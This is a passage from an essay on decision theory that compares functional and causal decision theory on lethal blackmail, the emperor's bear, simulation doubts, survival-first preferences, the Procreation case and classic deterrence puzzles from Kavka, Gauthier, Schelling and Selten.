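A perfect predictor never sends a letter to someone who would refuse to pay, so a target holding a lethal letter can infer that he will pay. One reader makes this point in a comment on Schwarz's review, arguing that nearly all the situations in which FDT agents do worse are logically impossible.

Schwarz answers that he always had fallible predictors in mind, and that the bad outcomes are possible if the predictor can be wrong. The emperor is fallible too. Of every thousand captives who would stand, he sends the bear after ten, who all die.

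The same reader argues that FDT still does better with a fallible predictor, because its bad outcomes are rare. Schwarz agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would rather compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. On that test, CDT agents generally do better, since they pay the blackmailer and run from the bear.

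Even judged as a policy, though, refusing a lethal threat when complying is cheap makes sense only if the predictor is very accurate. Suppose the target of the curse would accept a loss of up to $10 million to save his life. A policy of paying costs him about $1,000. A policy of refusing costs him $10 million multiplied by the chance that the blackmailer wrongly takes him for a payer. Refusing is better only if she makes that mistake with fewer than about one refuser in 10,000. In the original case, where he stood to lose $1,000,000, the threshold was about one in 1,000.

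If he cares only about his life and paying is completely safe, any chance that the predictor is wrong makes paying the better policy. But running kills the captive three times out of four, so standing can be her better policy even if the predictor is only 57% accurate. This difference doesn't show when the predictor is perfect, because refusing then carries no risk in either case.

### Whether the target might be a simulation

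Some defenders of FDT argue that a target can't be sure the letter is real. To forecast his response, the predictor may have simulated him receiving it. If the simulation is good enough, he can't tell whether he is the simulated one. If he is, his refusal would still prevent the real letter from being sent.

To apply the argument to the bear, suppose the emperor simulates each captive facing the loose bear instead of reading her face, and ignore his rare mistakes. A captive who sees the bear thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation. If she stands, she dies if she is real, but the real captive goes free if she is the simulation. Standing therefore gives the real captive a 50% chance of survival. If she runs, the real captive runs too and has a 25% chance, whether she is real or simulated. Standing is better whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 25%.

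But this assumes that she cares what happens to the real captive. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a self-interested simulation would care about itself. The emperor will switch the simulation off whatever it does, so its choice cannot affect its survival. A captive who wants only to save herself can therefore run in case she is real, and ignore the possibility that she is simulated.

Wei Dai develops this point in his comments on MacAskill's post. His updateless theory ranks whole histories of the world, and a history contains no marker showing which person in it is "me". An agent who follows the theory therefore has to care about its copies as much as itself. Dai thinks people plausibly have selfish values that need such a marker, and that the theory can't accommodate them. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person, before opening his eyes and seeing the bomb, would want to commit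 to taking the left box. Dai agrees, but he imagines the person answering that he never made that commitment, and that with his values it is rational to take the right box. Dai says he isn't sure how to respond, unless such selfish values are somehow mistaken.

The simulation argument distinguishes between two captives who behaved identically in the table. The mother wants her children to have a living parent, and if she is the simulation, she can help bring that about by standing still. The captive who wants only her own survival has no such reason. Here a goal beyond survival supports refusal after the threat has arrived, which it failed to do in the original case, but only because the mother doubts whether she is real.

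There are good reasons to reject that doubt. Schwarz says that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. Bentham's Bulldog says that he is conscious and that we can stipulate an unconscious simulation. But if being conscious affected his decision, an unconscious simulation would be a poor guide to it, so this stipulation may conflict with the predictor's accuracy.

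A simulated agent may also see something different from what the target sees. Dai notes that MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. If it sees an empty left box, anyone who sees a bomb there knows that he is real and that the predictor has made a mistake. Dai thinks he should then take the right box. In Ziz's version of the bear case, the emperor looks at a face through a spyglass instead of simulating anyone, so the captive has no reason to suspect that she exists only in his forecast.

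### What the release tells the captive about herself

The emperor told the captive in reply that she wouldn't stand. He is right 99% of the time, so she should take that seriously as evidence about herself.

Suppose that 1,000 captives vow to stand, and that half of them would do it. The emperor correctly frees 495 of the 500 who would stand. He lets the bear out on the other five, and on 495 of the 500 who would run. Only five of the 500 captives who see the bear coming, or 1%, would stand. A captive who began with even odds that she meant her vow should now be 99% sure that she didn't.

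Greater confidence in herself helps less than she might expect:

| Chance that her vow was true, before the emperor looks | Chance that it was true, once the bear is loose |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

Even someone who was 99% sure that she would stand should regard the question as unsettled when the cage opens. People find it hard to know how they would behave in mortal danger, and few could honestly claim to be more than 99% sure.

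This evidence supports the defenders of FDT in one respect. Most of the captives who see the bear had loudly declared a wish to be the kind of person who stands, but they never had a policy of standing. Their deaths don't count against the policy, because they weren't following it. If half of those who make the vow are sincere, we should expect to see many captives running for their lives even when standing works extremely well.

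But it doesn't settle what the captive should do. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise EDT because an EDT agent's choice can depend on how likely she already thinks she is to make it, and they say that CDT and FDT agents don't have this problem. An FDT captive may be nearly certain that she will run and still conclude that she should stand still. A CDT captive with the same evidence may run because running is safer. Neither should run merely because the emperor has predicted it. A captive who wants to prove that her vow was sincere can now do so only by standing still and dying.

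The evidence matters more before the emperor looks at her, when she could still gain from being a stander. But the wish to live that leads her to adopt the policy will also lead her to abandon it a minute later, so she needs something else to keep her still.

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that this could be loyalty to one's past self. The essay drops the claim that refusal is rational and proposes that people make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. It then retells the Bomb case from the agent's point of view, replacing the $100 fee with a few hours of cleaning up glitter. The agent sees the bomb, works out that his earlier self would have chosen the left box, and is terrified. He reaches for the safe box, but he would hate himself for betraying the person who made the commitment, so he takes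 the left box and burns to death.

According to the essay, whether anyone could keep such a commitment when his life was at stake is an empirical question. Even if someone could, the agent in the story no longer cares only about the outcomes he had in mind when he made it. He now values loyalty to his past self more than staying alive, which makes him like the captive who values refusal for its own sake. Someone who valued nothing above staying alive would feel no such loyalty, or too little to stand still in front of a bear.

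## What happens when survival outranks everything else

Suppose an agent always keeps to a policy once he has chosen it, even when his life is in danger. He might still choose a policy of paying threateners. Threateners sometimes mistake a refuser for someone who would pay, and the refuser may die as a result. Whether he should accept that risk depends on how often threateners make this mistake and how highly he values his life.

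### How often the threatener can be wrong

In the lethal version of the mechanical blackmail, a curse kills both the blackmailer and her target unless he pays. Let *d* be the sum she demands and *V* the value of his life in money. Let *e* be her error rate, which is the same for payers and refusers. She then sends her letter to a payer with probability 1 − *e*, and to a refuser with probability *e*. The expected losses are:

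Policy of paying: (1 − *e*) × *d*

Policy of refusing: *e* × *V*

Refusing is the better policy when the second figure is smaller than the first, which happens when

*e* < *d*/(*V* + *d*)

If *V* is $1,000,000 and the demand is $1,000, the exact threshold is 1 in 1,001.

A *V* of $1,000,000 means that the target regards a one-in-a-thousand risk of death and the loss of $1,000 as equally bad. He needn't own $1,000,000. Most people value their lives more highly than this, but the figure matches the damage in the original case. The sums also stand for utility, as they do in Yudkowsky and Soares, so losing his last $1,000 would count as a loss of more than $1,000.

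The same inequality gives the largest demand that he should meet at a given error rate. He should refuse any demand above *eV*/(1 − *e*):

| Blackmailer's error rate | Largest demand worth paying, if he chooses in advance |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,001 |
| 1% | $10,101 |
| 10% | $111,111 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 |

If he waits until the letter arrives, he will pay anything up to $1,000,000, however accurate the blackmailer is. At an error rate of 1%, she can get about 99 times as much from him as she could if he had chosen a policy in advance. At 50%, she is only guessing, so choosing in advance gains him nothing.

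It can make sense to pay small demands and refuse large ones, because a refuser runs the same risk of a mistaken letter whatever the sum but gains more by deterring a larger demand.

James, a commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory*, uses this kind of reasoning against Schwarz's case of the man who could escape ruin by paying $1. He supposes that the blackmailer is fallible and sometimes sends letters without considering how the target will respond. He argues that FDT then recommends paying if the demand is small enough, and that the theory can be used to work out how small. Schwarz accepts this, but replies that a blackmailer could still be so reliable that FDT recommends refusing to pay even $1.

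They are both right. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, Schwarz's blackmailer has to be wrong about fewer than one target in a million. No human blackmailer is that accurate, so we can learn little about ordinary extortion from the case. It still counts against FDT as a general theory of rational choice, and Schwarz uses it for that purpose.

A similar threshold applies to Bomb, where an agent can avoid a $100 fee by taking a box that almost certainly contains no bomb. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* says that taking that box is better as long as the agent values his life at no more than $100 trillion trillion, because the predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The post then values a life at $1,000,000, far below the limit. But some agents might not put any finite price on their lives.

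### An agent who will accept no risk for money

As *V* grows, the threshold *d*/(*V* + *d*) approaches zero. If the demand *d* is $1,000 and *V* is $1 billion, the threshold is about 1 in a million. The limiting case is an agent who gives survival lexical priority, which means he compares his options by his chance of survival and considers money only if those chances are exactly equal.

As in the previous section, if paying is completely safe, any chance of a mistaken letter makes paying the better policy for him. This is true however large the demand is, and choosing in advance doesn't help him.

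An agent who ranks survival above everything else would adopt a policy of refusing only if he were certain that the blackmailer never made mistakes. Paying and refusing would then both be perfectly safe, and refusing would save him money, though if he cared only about survival he would have no reason to prefer either policy. In practice nobody could be certain that a blackmailer was infallible, so he would pay.

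His preferences are consistent. He ranks outcomes by his chance of survival, and by money only when those chances are equal. If he prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, he also prefers the first to the third. Nobody can lead him through a series of exchanges, each of which he welcomes, that leaves him with the same chance of survival and less money. Each exchange he welcomes moves him up his own ranking, so he can't end up lower than where he began.

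What he violates is continuity, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers outcome A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that there be some probability *p*, above zero and below one, that makes him indifferent between these two options:

- getting B for certain;
- getting A with probability *p* and C with probability 1 − *p*.

Let A be living and keeping $1,000, B living without the $1,000, and C dying. A target who values his life at $1,000,000 is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of A and a 0.1% chance of C. An agent who puts survival first prefers B to any gamble between A and C that carries a risk of death, even one in a trillion. No single number can represent how much he values each outcome, because any finite value for his life would make some risk worth taking. CDT, EDT and FDT all use such numbers, so to apply them to him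 we have to compare pairs of numbers instead, as in the dictionary ranking.

It is debatable whether a rational agent has to satisfy continuity. Some people find it plausible that no one should risk death to save a dollar, though they accept a small risk of death themselves when they drive to the shops. A series of harms could start with losing a dollar and end with death, each slightly worse than the one before. Most people would rather face a one-in-a-billion risk of the next harm than be certain to suffer the present one. If someone has that preference at every step and combines risks in the usual way, he should accept some minute risk of death to save the dollar. To avoid this conclusion, an agent who puts survival first has to reject that preference at the last step. He must prefer the certain loss of his sight and all his limbs to a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. This preference is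 consistent, but few people would want to have it.

It also makes him easy to exploit. A threatener can do so by credibly threatening to add one in a billion to his chance of dying. Someone who valued his life at $1,000,000 would pay a tenth of a cent to avoid that risk, while this agent would hand over everything he could safely do without. He doesn't think he has made a mistake, because each payment gets him something he values more than money.

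The same ranking makes him pay his debts very reliably, as long as he chooses by policy. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* describes a case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man is dying in a desert. A being that can predict him perfectly will rescue him only if it expects him to give it one cent once he has recovered. If he decides only after recovering, paying can no longer affect his survival, so he keeps the cent. The being foresees this and leaves him to die. If he chooses a policy while still in the desert, he will pay. He would pay any amount he could safely afford, to any predictor more accurate than a coin toss, because payers are more likely to be rescued.

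So choosing in advance helps this agent keep a bargain that saves his life, but it doesn't help him refuse a demand for money that he can safely pay. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* says that taking the left box in Bomb is as rational as paying after the rescue. That may be true for someone who values his life at a moderate sum of money. But an agent who puts survival first pays his rescuer in order to live, and he won't take the left box for the same reason.

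### When paying is more dangerous

These results change if paying can also kill him. Let *r* be the probability that a payment leads to his death, perhaps because the handover goes wrong. Each payment then has an expected cost of *d* + *rV*, so refusing is better when

*e* < (*d* + *rV*)/(*V* + *d* + *rV*)

As *V* grows, this threshold now approaches *r*/(1 + *r*) instead of zero. If a payment is fatal one time in a hundred, that limit is about 1%, so an agent who puts survival first should refuse if the blackmailer is wrong about fewer than 1 in 101 targets. In the bear case, where running is fatal 75% of the time, the same formula gives an error rate of 43%, which matches the 57% accuracy in the previous section.

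If an agent puts survival above everything else, the size of a demand doesn't affect whether he pays it. He will pay $1,000,000 if paying is even slightly safer than refusing, and won't pay a cent if it is slightly more dangerous. A threatener who wants to exploit him should therefore make paying as safe as she can.

Paying can also be dangerous because it invites further demands. Suppose that refusing a threat carries a 5% risk of death but ends the matter, while paying leads to a series of twenty threats, each with a 1% risk even if the target pays. His chance of dying at some point in the series is:

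1 − 0.99^20 = 18.2%

If he wants to live, he should refuse the first demand. Like the shopkeeper who expects more visits from the gang, he doesn't need FDT or a policy chosen in advance to see this.

He also gains nothing by paying today and planning to refuse tomorrow, because he would face the 1% risk today and then the same 5% risk tomorrow. Delay makes sense only if he expects the demands to stop soon or refusing to become safer.

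Which option is safer depends on how many threats he expects. Five payments carry a combined risk of 4.9%, so paying is slightly safer than a single refusal if there will be no more than five threats. Six payments carry a risk of 5.9%, so refusing is safer if there will be six or more. Refusing also has to stop the threats quickly. If he had to refuse four times before they stopped, at a 5% risk each time, his chance of dying would be 18.5%, slightly higher than if he had paid all twenty times.

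A threatener can therefore gain by convincing her target that this demand is the last. If he believes her, he no longer expects giving in to invite more threats, so it looks safe again. He may doubt her, because giving in would show her that threats work on him. But a threatener who is about to leave the country, or whose curse works only once, might convince him.

A series of payments can endanger the target by making him poorer, even if each payment is otherwise safe. An agent who cares only about survival still needs money for food, medicine and somewhere to live. At some point, paying again will shorten his life by more than refusing would, and he will then refuse, even if he has no pride or principles.

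A careful threatener will stop before she reaches that point. She can take his savings but leave him enough to eat, or demand work instead of money and keep him healthy so he can do it. His wish to survive protects only what he would die sooner without, and most people would want to keep much more than that.

### Refusing some of the time

The thresholds so far compare always giving in with always refusing. But a target can refuse some demands at random, which may be enough to deter a threatener who stands to lose something if the target refuses.

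Let *c* be the threatener's loss when a target refuses, and *p* the probability that he pays. She gains *d* if he pays and loses *c* if he doesn't, so a threat is profitable on average only if *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. That happens when

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *d*)

In the original mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses a demand for $1,000. She profits only if he is more than 99.9% likely to pay. A target who refused one demand in a thousand would cost her an average of $1 per threat.

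The target can make larger demands equally unprofitable by refusing them more often. These are the refusal rates that would leave her with no average profit if she stood to lose $1,000,000:

| Demand | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | 1.0% |
| $100,000 | 9.1% |
| $1,000,000 | 50% |

Refusing occasionally can work much better than always paying or always refusing. Suppose that 99% of blackmailers know exactly how often the target refuses and avoid unprofitable threats, while the other 1% threaten everyone. The demand is $1,000, and refusing costs the target $1,000,000. If he always pays, he loses $1,000 per blackmailer. If he always refuses, he loses an average of $10,000 per blackmailer, because the 1% threaten him anyway. If he refuses one time in a thousand, he still deters the 99%, and his average loss falls to about $20, half from payments and half from refusals.

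But a refusal rate of 0.1% can deter a blackmailer only if she knows about it. After watching the target pay ten times, she couldn't tell him from someone who always pays. She would need either thousands of observations or an accurate model of how he decides. He could make his refusals easier to notice by refusing more often. In this example, he would still do better than if he always paid, as long as he refused less than about 10% of the time.

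Partial refusal also requires that the blackmailer have something to lose. If a refusal costs her $100 instead of $1,000,000, he has to refuse a $1,000 demand more than 91% of the time to make the threat unprofitable. If a refusal costs her nothing, any chance of payment makes the threat worth sending.

When paying is safe, none of this helps a target who puts survival first. If the curse is lethal, refusing one time in a thousand gives him a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying because of a careless blackmailer. Someone who valued his life at $1,000,000 would accept that risk to keep $1,000, but this target won't accept any additional risk of death to save money, so he still pays every time.

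The blackmailer, like her target, might also put survival above everything else. Since the curse would kill her too, she would avoid anyone with even a tiny chance of refusing, however much money he had. A target willing to accept that tiny chance would be safe from her, but one who also put survival first could not deter her, because he would not accept even that chance.

A target who decides at random whether to refuse must also act on the result. Suppose he rolls dice when a letter arrives, and the result is to refuse. His reason to ignore that result is the same as the captive's reason to run from the bear. If he would reroll every refusal, his true refusal rate is zero, and a perceptive blackmailer will treat him as someone who pays.

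### Agents who value having come to exist

FDT can also have the strange result that an agent who greatly values his existence should accept a loss because his existence depends, in FDT's sense, on his willingness to accept it.

Schwarz gives an example called Procreation in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father might well have had none. So under FDT the man should have children, and he ends up much worse off than a CDT agent, who would decline.

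*Defending Functional Decision Theory* puts numbers on this. A life without children is worth $1,000,000 to the man and a life with them $100,000, while never existing is worth nothing. If he would have children, there is a 99% chance that his father did too, and so that he exists. If he wouldn't, the chance is 1%. An FDT agent therefore compares these values:

Having children: 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000

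Not having children: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

He has children. A CDT agent takes his existence as given, so he compares $100,000 with $1,000,000 and chooses not to have children. The post puts the CDT agent's advantage at $990,000, but on its own figures it is $901,000.

The FDT agent's choice depends on how closely his father's decision tracks his own. With these values, he should have children only if the two decisions match more than 91% of the time. If he gave lexical priority to having existed, he would have children even if the decisions matched only slightly more often than chance, however miserable the children made him. Like the survival-first agent, he would give up anything else for the outcome he ranks first, but in his case that outcome has already happened.

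A commenter on Schwarz's review argues that the case is impossible. The son has children because his father reasoned the same way, the father because the grandfather did, and so on. The chain must begin with someone whose existence didn't depend on such a choice. That ancestor would have had no reason to accept a miserable life, so he would have had no children, and none of his descendants would exist. James makes a similar point about the father alone. Schwarz answers that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This avoids the contradiction, because a reasonable belief can be false. At least one ancestor's situation must have been different, but the son may not know whose.

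*Defending Functional Decision Theory* instead objects that the comparison is unfair because the two sons face different probabilities. Schwarz specifies that the father followed FDT, so an FDT son's existence depends on what his own theory recommends, while a CDT son's doesn't. If the father had followed CDT, the result would be reversed. Both sons would decline to have children, but the FDT son would live happily and the CDT son would almost certainly never have existed.

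This objection seems only partly right. The father doesn't examine his son's decision theory, and both sons could have the same father and the same options. The probabilities differ only if we accept FDT's account of what depends on what, which is the point in dispute. But the example doesn't show that CDT is a better theory for everyone to follow, since the CDT son is well off because his father followed a theory that the son rejects.

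Another commenter on Schwarz's review proposes a case with the same structure in which nobody's existence is at stake. In Schwarz's restatement, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She would have given him only $10 if she hadn't worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9. An FDT agent returns the $9, since ending up with $11 is better than getting $10. A CDT agent keeps all $20, even though he got that much only because of what FDT recommends. Alice never considered which theory Fred follows, so it is hard to say that she treats FDT agents unfairly.

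To remove this advantage, *Defending Functional Decision Theory* proposes a variant called Procreation*, in which the father followed whatever procedure the son follows. FDT agents then have children and live miserably, while CDT agents have none and almost certainly don't exist. The post concludes that FDT wins. A commenter objects that the man making the decision already exists, so he can't be uncertain whether he does.

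The disagreement is partly about whom to count. Imagine 1,000 possible men who would have children and 1,000 who wouldn't, with the same figures as before:

| | Would have children | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Number who exist | 990 | 10 |
| Average value per possible man | $99,000 | $10,000 |
| Average value per existing man | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

FDT's recommendation does better on the first average, and declining does better on the second. In the blackmail case, the refusers who are never threatened are real people who keep their money. In Procreation*, most of those who would decline to have children never exist, so it isn't clear that anyone has lost anything. Their absence counts as a loss only if it is bad for someone never to have existed.

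An agent who wants to survive doesn't have to accept that assumption. *You're in Newcomb's Box* points out that some people would hate to cease existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. A wish to survive is about the future, so someone with only that wish can ignore Procreation but still has to decide what to do about threats.

The essay nevertheless tries to show that people who do value having existed face such choices in real life. It begins with people who are offered two boxes containing $100 each and may take both or only the second. A god, Prometheus, had looked through blueprints for human embryos and created only the people he expected to take just the second box. Someone who reasons as in Newcomb's problem, and who values having existed at more than $100, may leave the first box behind.

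The essay then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. People exist because their ancestors reproduced, so someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem should supposedly try to have as many descendants as possible, even if he has to cheat or kill. The essay recommends balancing the chance of having existed against everything else one values, and obeying evolution completely only if never having existed would be infinitely bad. That exception again gives one value lexical priority, this time existence instead of survival. The essay treats its conclusion as repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

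Several commenters point out that evolution is a poor predictor, since it has no model of anyone's decisions and no foresight. A person exists because his ancestors had children, and he will still exist if he has none. One commenter compares the case to the smoking lesion problem. A gene might make people both less likely to have children and less likely to have been born, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Choosing to have children doesn't change which genes someone inherited.

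The essay's defenders reply that genes can influence the whole process by which people decide, in which case ancestors with the same genes would have decided the same way. A person's decision could then be some evidence of what his ancestors decided. But FDT requires that both decisions depend on the same procedure, and a shared tendency is much weaker than that. The connection is more plausible between a son and a father who thought about the question in the same terms, as in Procreation, than between a person and natural selection.

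*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* makes a more modest claim about evolution. It compares natural selection to the being in the desert, and parents to the man who pays after his rescue. Parents bear large costs for their children, and people who weren't disposed to do so left fewer descendants. The essay considers two explanations of what parents do:

- they value their children's welfare as well as their own;
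- they value only their own welfare, but selection has left them with a way of deciding that pays for benefits already received.

According to the essay, these explanations predict the same behaviour, but the second is better because it assumes less about what parents value. The first commenter would rather say that selection shaped what people want and left them with an ordinary way of deciding. The essay's choice seems hard to justify, since the second explanation replaces a familiar motive, love for one's children, with an unfamiliar kind of reasoning.

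Even if the essay is right, it explains where a disposition came from without showing that a parent has reason to act on it now. Selection can favour parents who make sacrifices whether or not they value having existed. A parent who cared only about himself, and who based his choices on what he could still affect, would see that his own birth was no longer at risk and could stop making sacrifices.

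## Whether to carry out a commitment that has failed to deter

Military strategists argued about commitments like the captive's long before anyone wrote about timeless decision theory. Frederick Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a position that became influential in the 1950s. Its supporters accepted that using nuclear weapons would be irrational, since a full-scale exchange would be suicidal. But they thought that seriously threatening to use them could still be rational, because the threat might prevent an attack.

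A country that vows nuclear retaliation is in much the same position as the target of a threat who vows not to give in. Each promises to do something that will hurt, hoping never to have to do it. If the time comes, the vow has already failed to deter, and keeping it won't change that. The main difference is that nuclear retaliation would also kill millions of bystanders, so it is harder to defend morally.

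In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) gives a case in which keeping the vow means death. Two people live on a desert island, and each can read the other's intentions. One of them regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other her slave. He can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he makes himself into one and reasonably expects her to notice. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. The question is whether he should give it to her.

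### Removing the option to comply

He might have avoided the problem by making it impossible to comply. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the advantage of removing one's own options in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to get it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows it to the seller. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that the buyer won't pay that price, so the buyer gains by having made one of his own options worse.

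The man on the island could similarly throw his coconuts into the sea while the threatener watched. Shops do the same when they put up signs saying that staff can't open the safe. If a robber comes in anyway, the shop assistant has no decision to make, so nobody can call her refusal irrational. But this method protects a target only against demands for things he can get rid of. If the threatener wanted the man's labour, he would have to injure himself to make it unavailable.

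A defender can also hand the decision to someone or something else. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, mentions two candidates that earlier writers had considered: people known to be eager to punish the offence, and machines that retaliate automatically. He adds a third, the defender's own future self, altered to be willing to retaliate. The program in the mechanical blackmail case works like the retaliating machines.

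### Vows that nobody would believe

A target with no such device can only give his word, and the threatener can work out whether he would keep it. Game theorists do this by reasoning backwards from the last choice in a game.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, describes two farmers who share a lane and have always maintained it together. The neighbour now thinks of stopping, because the farmer needs the lane and would have to maintain it anyway. The farmer vows to let it fall into ruin if the neighbour stops. The possible outcomes are:

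- The neighbour keeps helping. This is the farmer's best outcome and the neighbour's second best.
- The neighbour stops.
  - The farmer maintains the lane alone. This is the farmer's second-best outcome and the neighbour's best.
  - The farmer lets the lane go. This is the worst outcome for both.

If the neighbour believes the vow, he keeps helping. Neither of them can do better by changing plans on his own, so game theorists call this pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But it relies on a vow the farmer would break. If the neighbour stopped helping, the farmer would still maintain the lane, because that is his second-best outcome and not maintaining it is his worst. The neighbour can foresee this, so he stops.

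In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, subgame perfection, that excludes such equilibria. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards. Each player's plan must be the best response to the other's in every subgame, including those the plan was supposed to prevent.

The man on the island fails this test, since he would rather lose a coconut than die, but the threatener fails it too. If he refused, she would go without a coconut rather than blow herself up. Knowing this, he could safely refuse, and she would gain nothing by threatening him. So backward reasoning favours the target unless the threatener can bind herself. Parfit supposes that she has become disposed to carry out her threats, which binds her, so a target who isn't bound will comply.

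### Building a reputation

Selten also found a case where this reasoning seems to lead to a bad decision. In his chain-store paradox, published in 1978, a chain has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. The chain earns 5 in a town if the competitor stays out. If she opens, the chain earns 2 by sharing the market and 0 by starting a price war. The competitor earns 1 by staying out, 2 if the market is shared and 0 in a price war.

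In the last town, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market. The last competitor will therefore open a store regardless of what happened earlier. A price war in the nineteenth town can't deter her, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain ends up with a total payoff of 40. If it had fought the first five competitors and frightened off the other fifteen, it would have earned 75. Selten accepted the logic but said that if he ran the chain, he would fight in the early towns.

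David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, offered a solution in 1982. They supposed that competitors are unsure what the chain wants and see a small chance that it is the kind of firm that always fights. An ordinary firm can then gain by fighting early on, because competitors will think it more likely to be one that always fights.

To apply this to threats, suppose that twenty threateners approach a target in turn, each knowing how he responded to the earlier ones. Each threatener gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000 if he refuses. Paying costs the target $1,000 and refusing costs him $1,500. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that he is unyielding, meaning he always refuses. Otherwise he is an ordinary target, who would pay if there were only one demand.

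An ordinary target will pay the last threatener, so she stays away only if she thinks there is at least an even chance that the target is unyielding. A smaller chance can deter the threatener before her. Suppose both threateners think the chance is a quarter. If an ordinary target would refuse the earlier threatener a third of the time, the total chance of a refusal is one half, and she can only expect to break even. If the target does refuse, the last threatener will raise her estimate from a quarter to a half, which may be enough to keep her away.

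The next threatener is deterred if the target seems likely enough to be unyielding, and each additional threatener in the queue halves the probability required. When ten remain, a 1-in-1,024 chance is enough. In this example, the first eleven threateners leave the target alone, even though he is almost certainly an ordinary man and has never refused anyone.

Here an ordinary target can have a good reason to refuse, because losing an extra $500 today can spare him later demands. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis notes that staking one's reputation can remove the paradox of deterrence, because carrying out the threat then serves some purpose.

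But if refusing is always fatal, an ordinary target will never refuse in order to seem unyielding. The threatener then has to worry only about targets who really are unyielding, and it makes no difference to her how many other threateners are waiting. With the sums above, she would stay away only if the chance that the target was really unyielding was at least one half.

The threatener on the island has more to lose than $1,000. If she valued her life at $1,000,000 and a coconut at $1, a one-in-a-million chance that the man would refuse should be enough to deter her. An ordinary man could therefore be safe as long as she couldn't tell whether he would refuse. Parfit rules this out by making them transparent to each other. To be safe, the man then has to be someone who would refuse, even though refusing would gain him nothing.

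### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Can a rational person become like that simply by deciding to? Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because its enemy would probably detect a bluff. The nation also knows that retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and the fallout might destroy the human race.

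Kavka argues that forming the intention is nevertheless right, since it will very probably prevent a catastrophe and carries only a small risk of causing one. He rejects most people's assumption that it is wrong to intend to do something one knows to be wrong, because an intention can have effects even if nobody ever acts on it. An intention formed to deter an attack is unusual because, if it works, the occasion to act on it never arises.

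But Kavka also argues that a leader who is both rational and good cannot form this intention. A rational person's intentions depend on her view of the reasons for and against an act, and she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. She can pledge to do it, but that is only trying to intend it. To succeed, she would have to become a worse person, perhaps through re-education that made her care more about revenge than about innocent lives. He concludes that it can be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself.

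Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, raises the problem with an example that doesn't involve war. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a deal involving a vial of toxin. In Gauthier's retelling, the toxin would make the person miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire, who is very good at reading intentions, will pay him $1,000,000 at midnight if he believes the person intends to drink it at eight the next morning. The person doesn't have to drink it to keep the money.

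He knows at midnight that by morning the money will either be in his account or not, and that drinking the toxin will only make him ill. In Kavka's view it could not be rational to drink it, so someone who expects to be rational in the morning can't intend to drink it, however much he wants the money.

On this account, if the man on the island prefers his life to a coconut and remains rational, he can't form an intention to refuse just by resolving to. He would have to change himself indirectly, which Kavka compares to a lazy student enrolling at a good college in the hope of picking up his classmates' habits. If the man succeeded, his disposition to refuse would be rational in the sense that having it served his aims, but it would still be a disposition to act against his own judgment of what he had most reason to do.

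### Gauthier's defence of refusal

David Gauthier thought that a rational person could form such intentions. In his 1984 paper on deterrence, he argued that an intention is rational if forming it gives the agent the best prospects, and that an act is rational if it carries out a rational intention. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, contrasts this with the standard theory, on which an intention is rational only if the intended act is rational.

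So on Gauthier's early view, the man on the island is right to refuse and die, because he had good reason to become someone who ignores threats, and such a person refuses the coconut. Parfit reports that Gauthier accepted this conclusion.

Lewis agreed with Gauthier that it could be rational to form an intention to retaliate, but denied that this made it rational to retaliate. Gauthier had called this position inconsistent, arguing that anyone who accepts a policy must also accept the acts it requires. Lewis answered that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so he could approve of the first and condemn the second. He admitted that, unfortunately, forming the intention may cause the retaliation.

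Brams and Kilgour, who applied game theory to deterrence, object that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if precommitments ensure that the defender will carry out the threat. If so, the theory doesn't replace Schelling's devices, because the man on the island still needs something to make him refuse when he sees the bomb.

### Gauthier's retreat

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about most threats, though not about promises. In *Assure and Threaten*, he imagines a farmer whose crops will be ready next week and whose neighbour's will be ready a week later. The neighbour will help only if the farmer sincerely promises to help in return. But the farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so once he has been helped, he gains nothing by returning the help.

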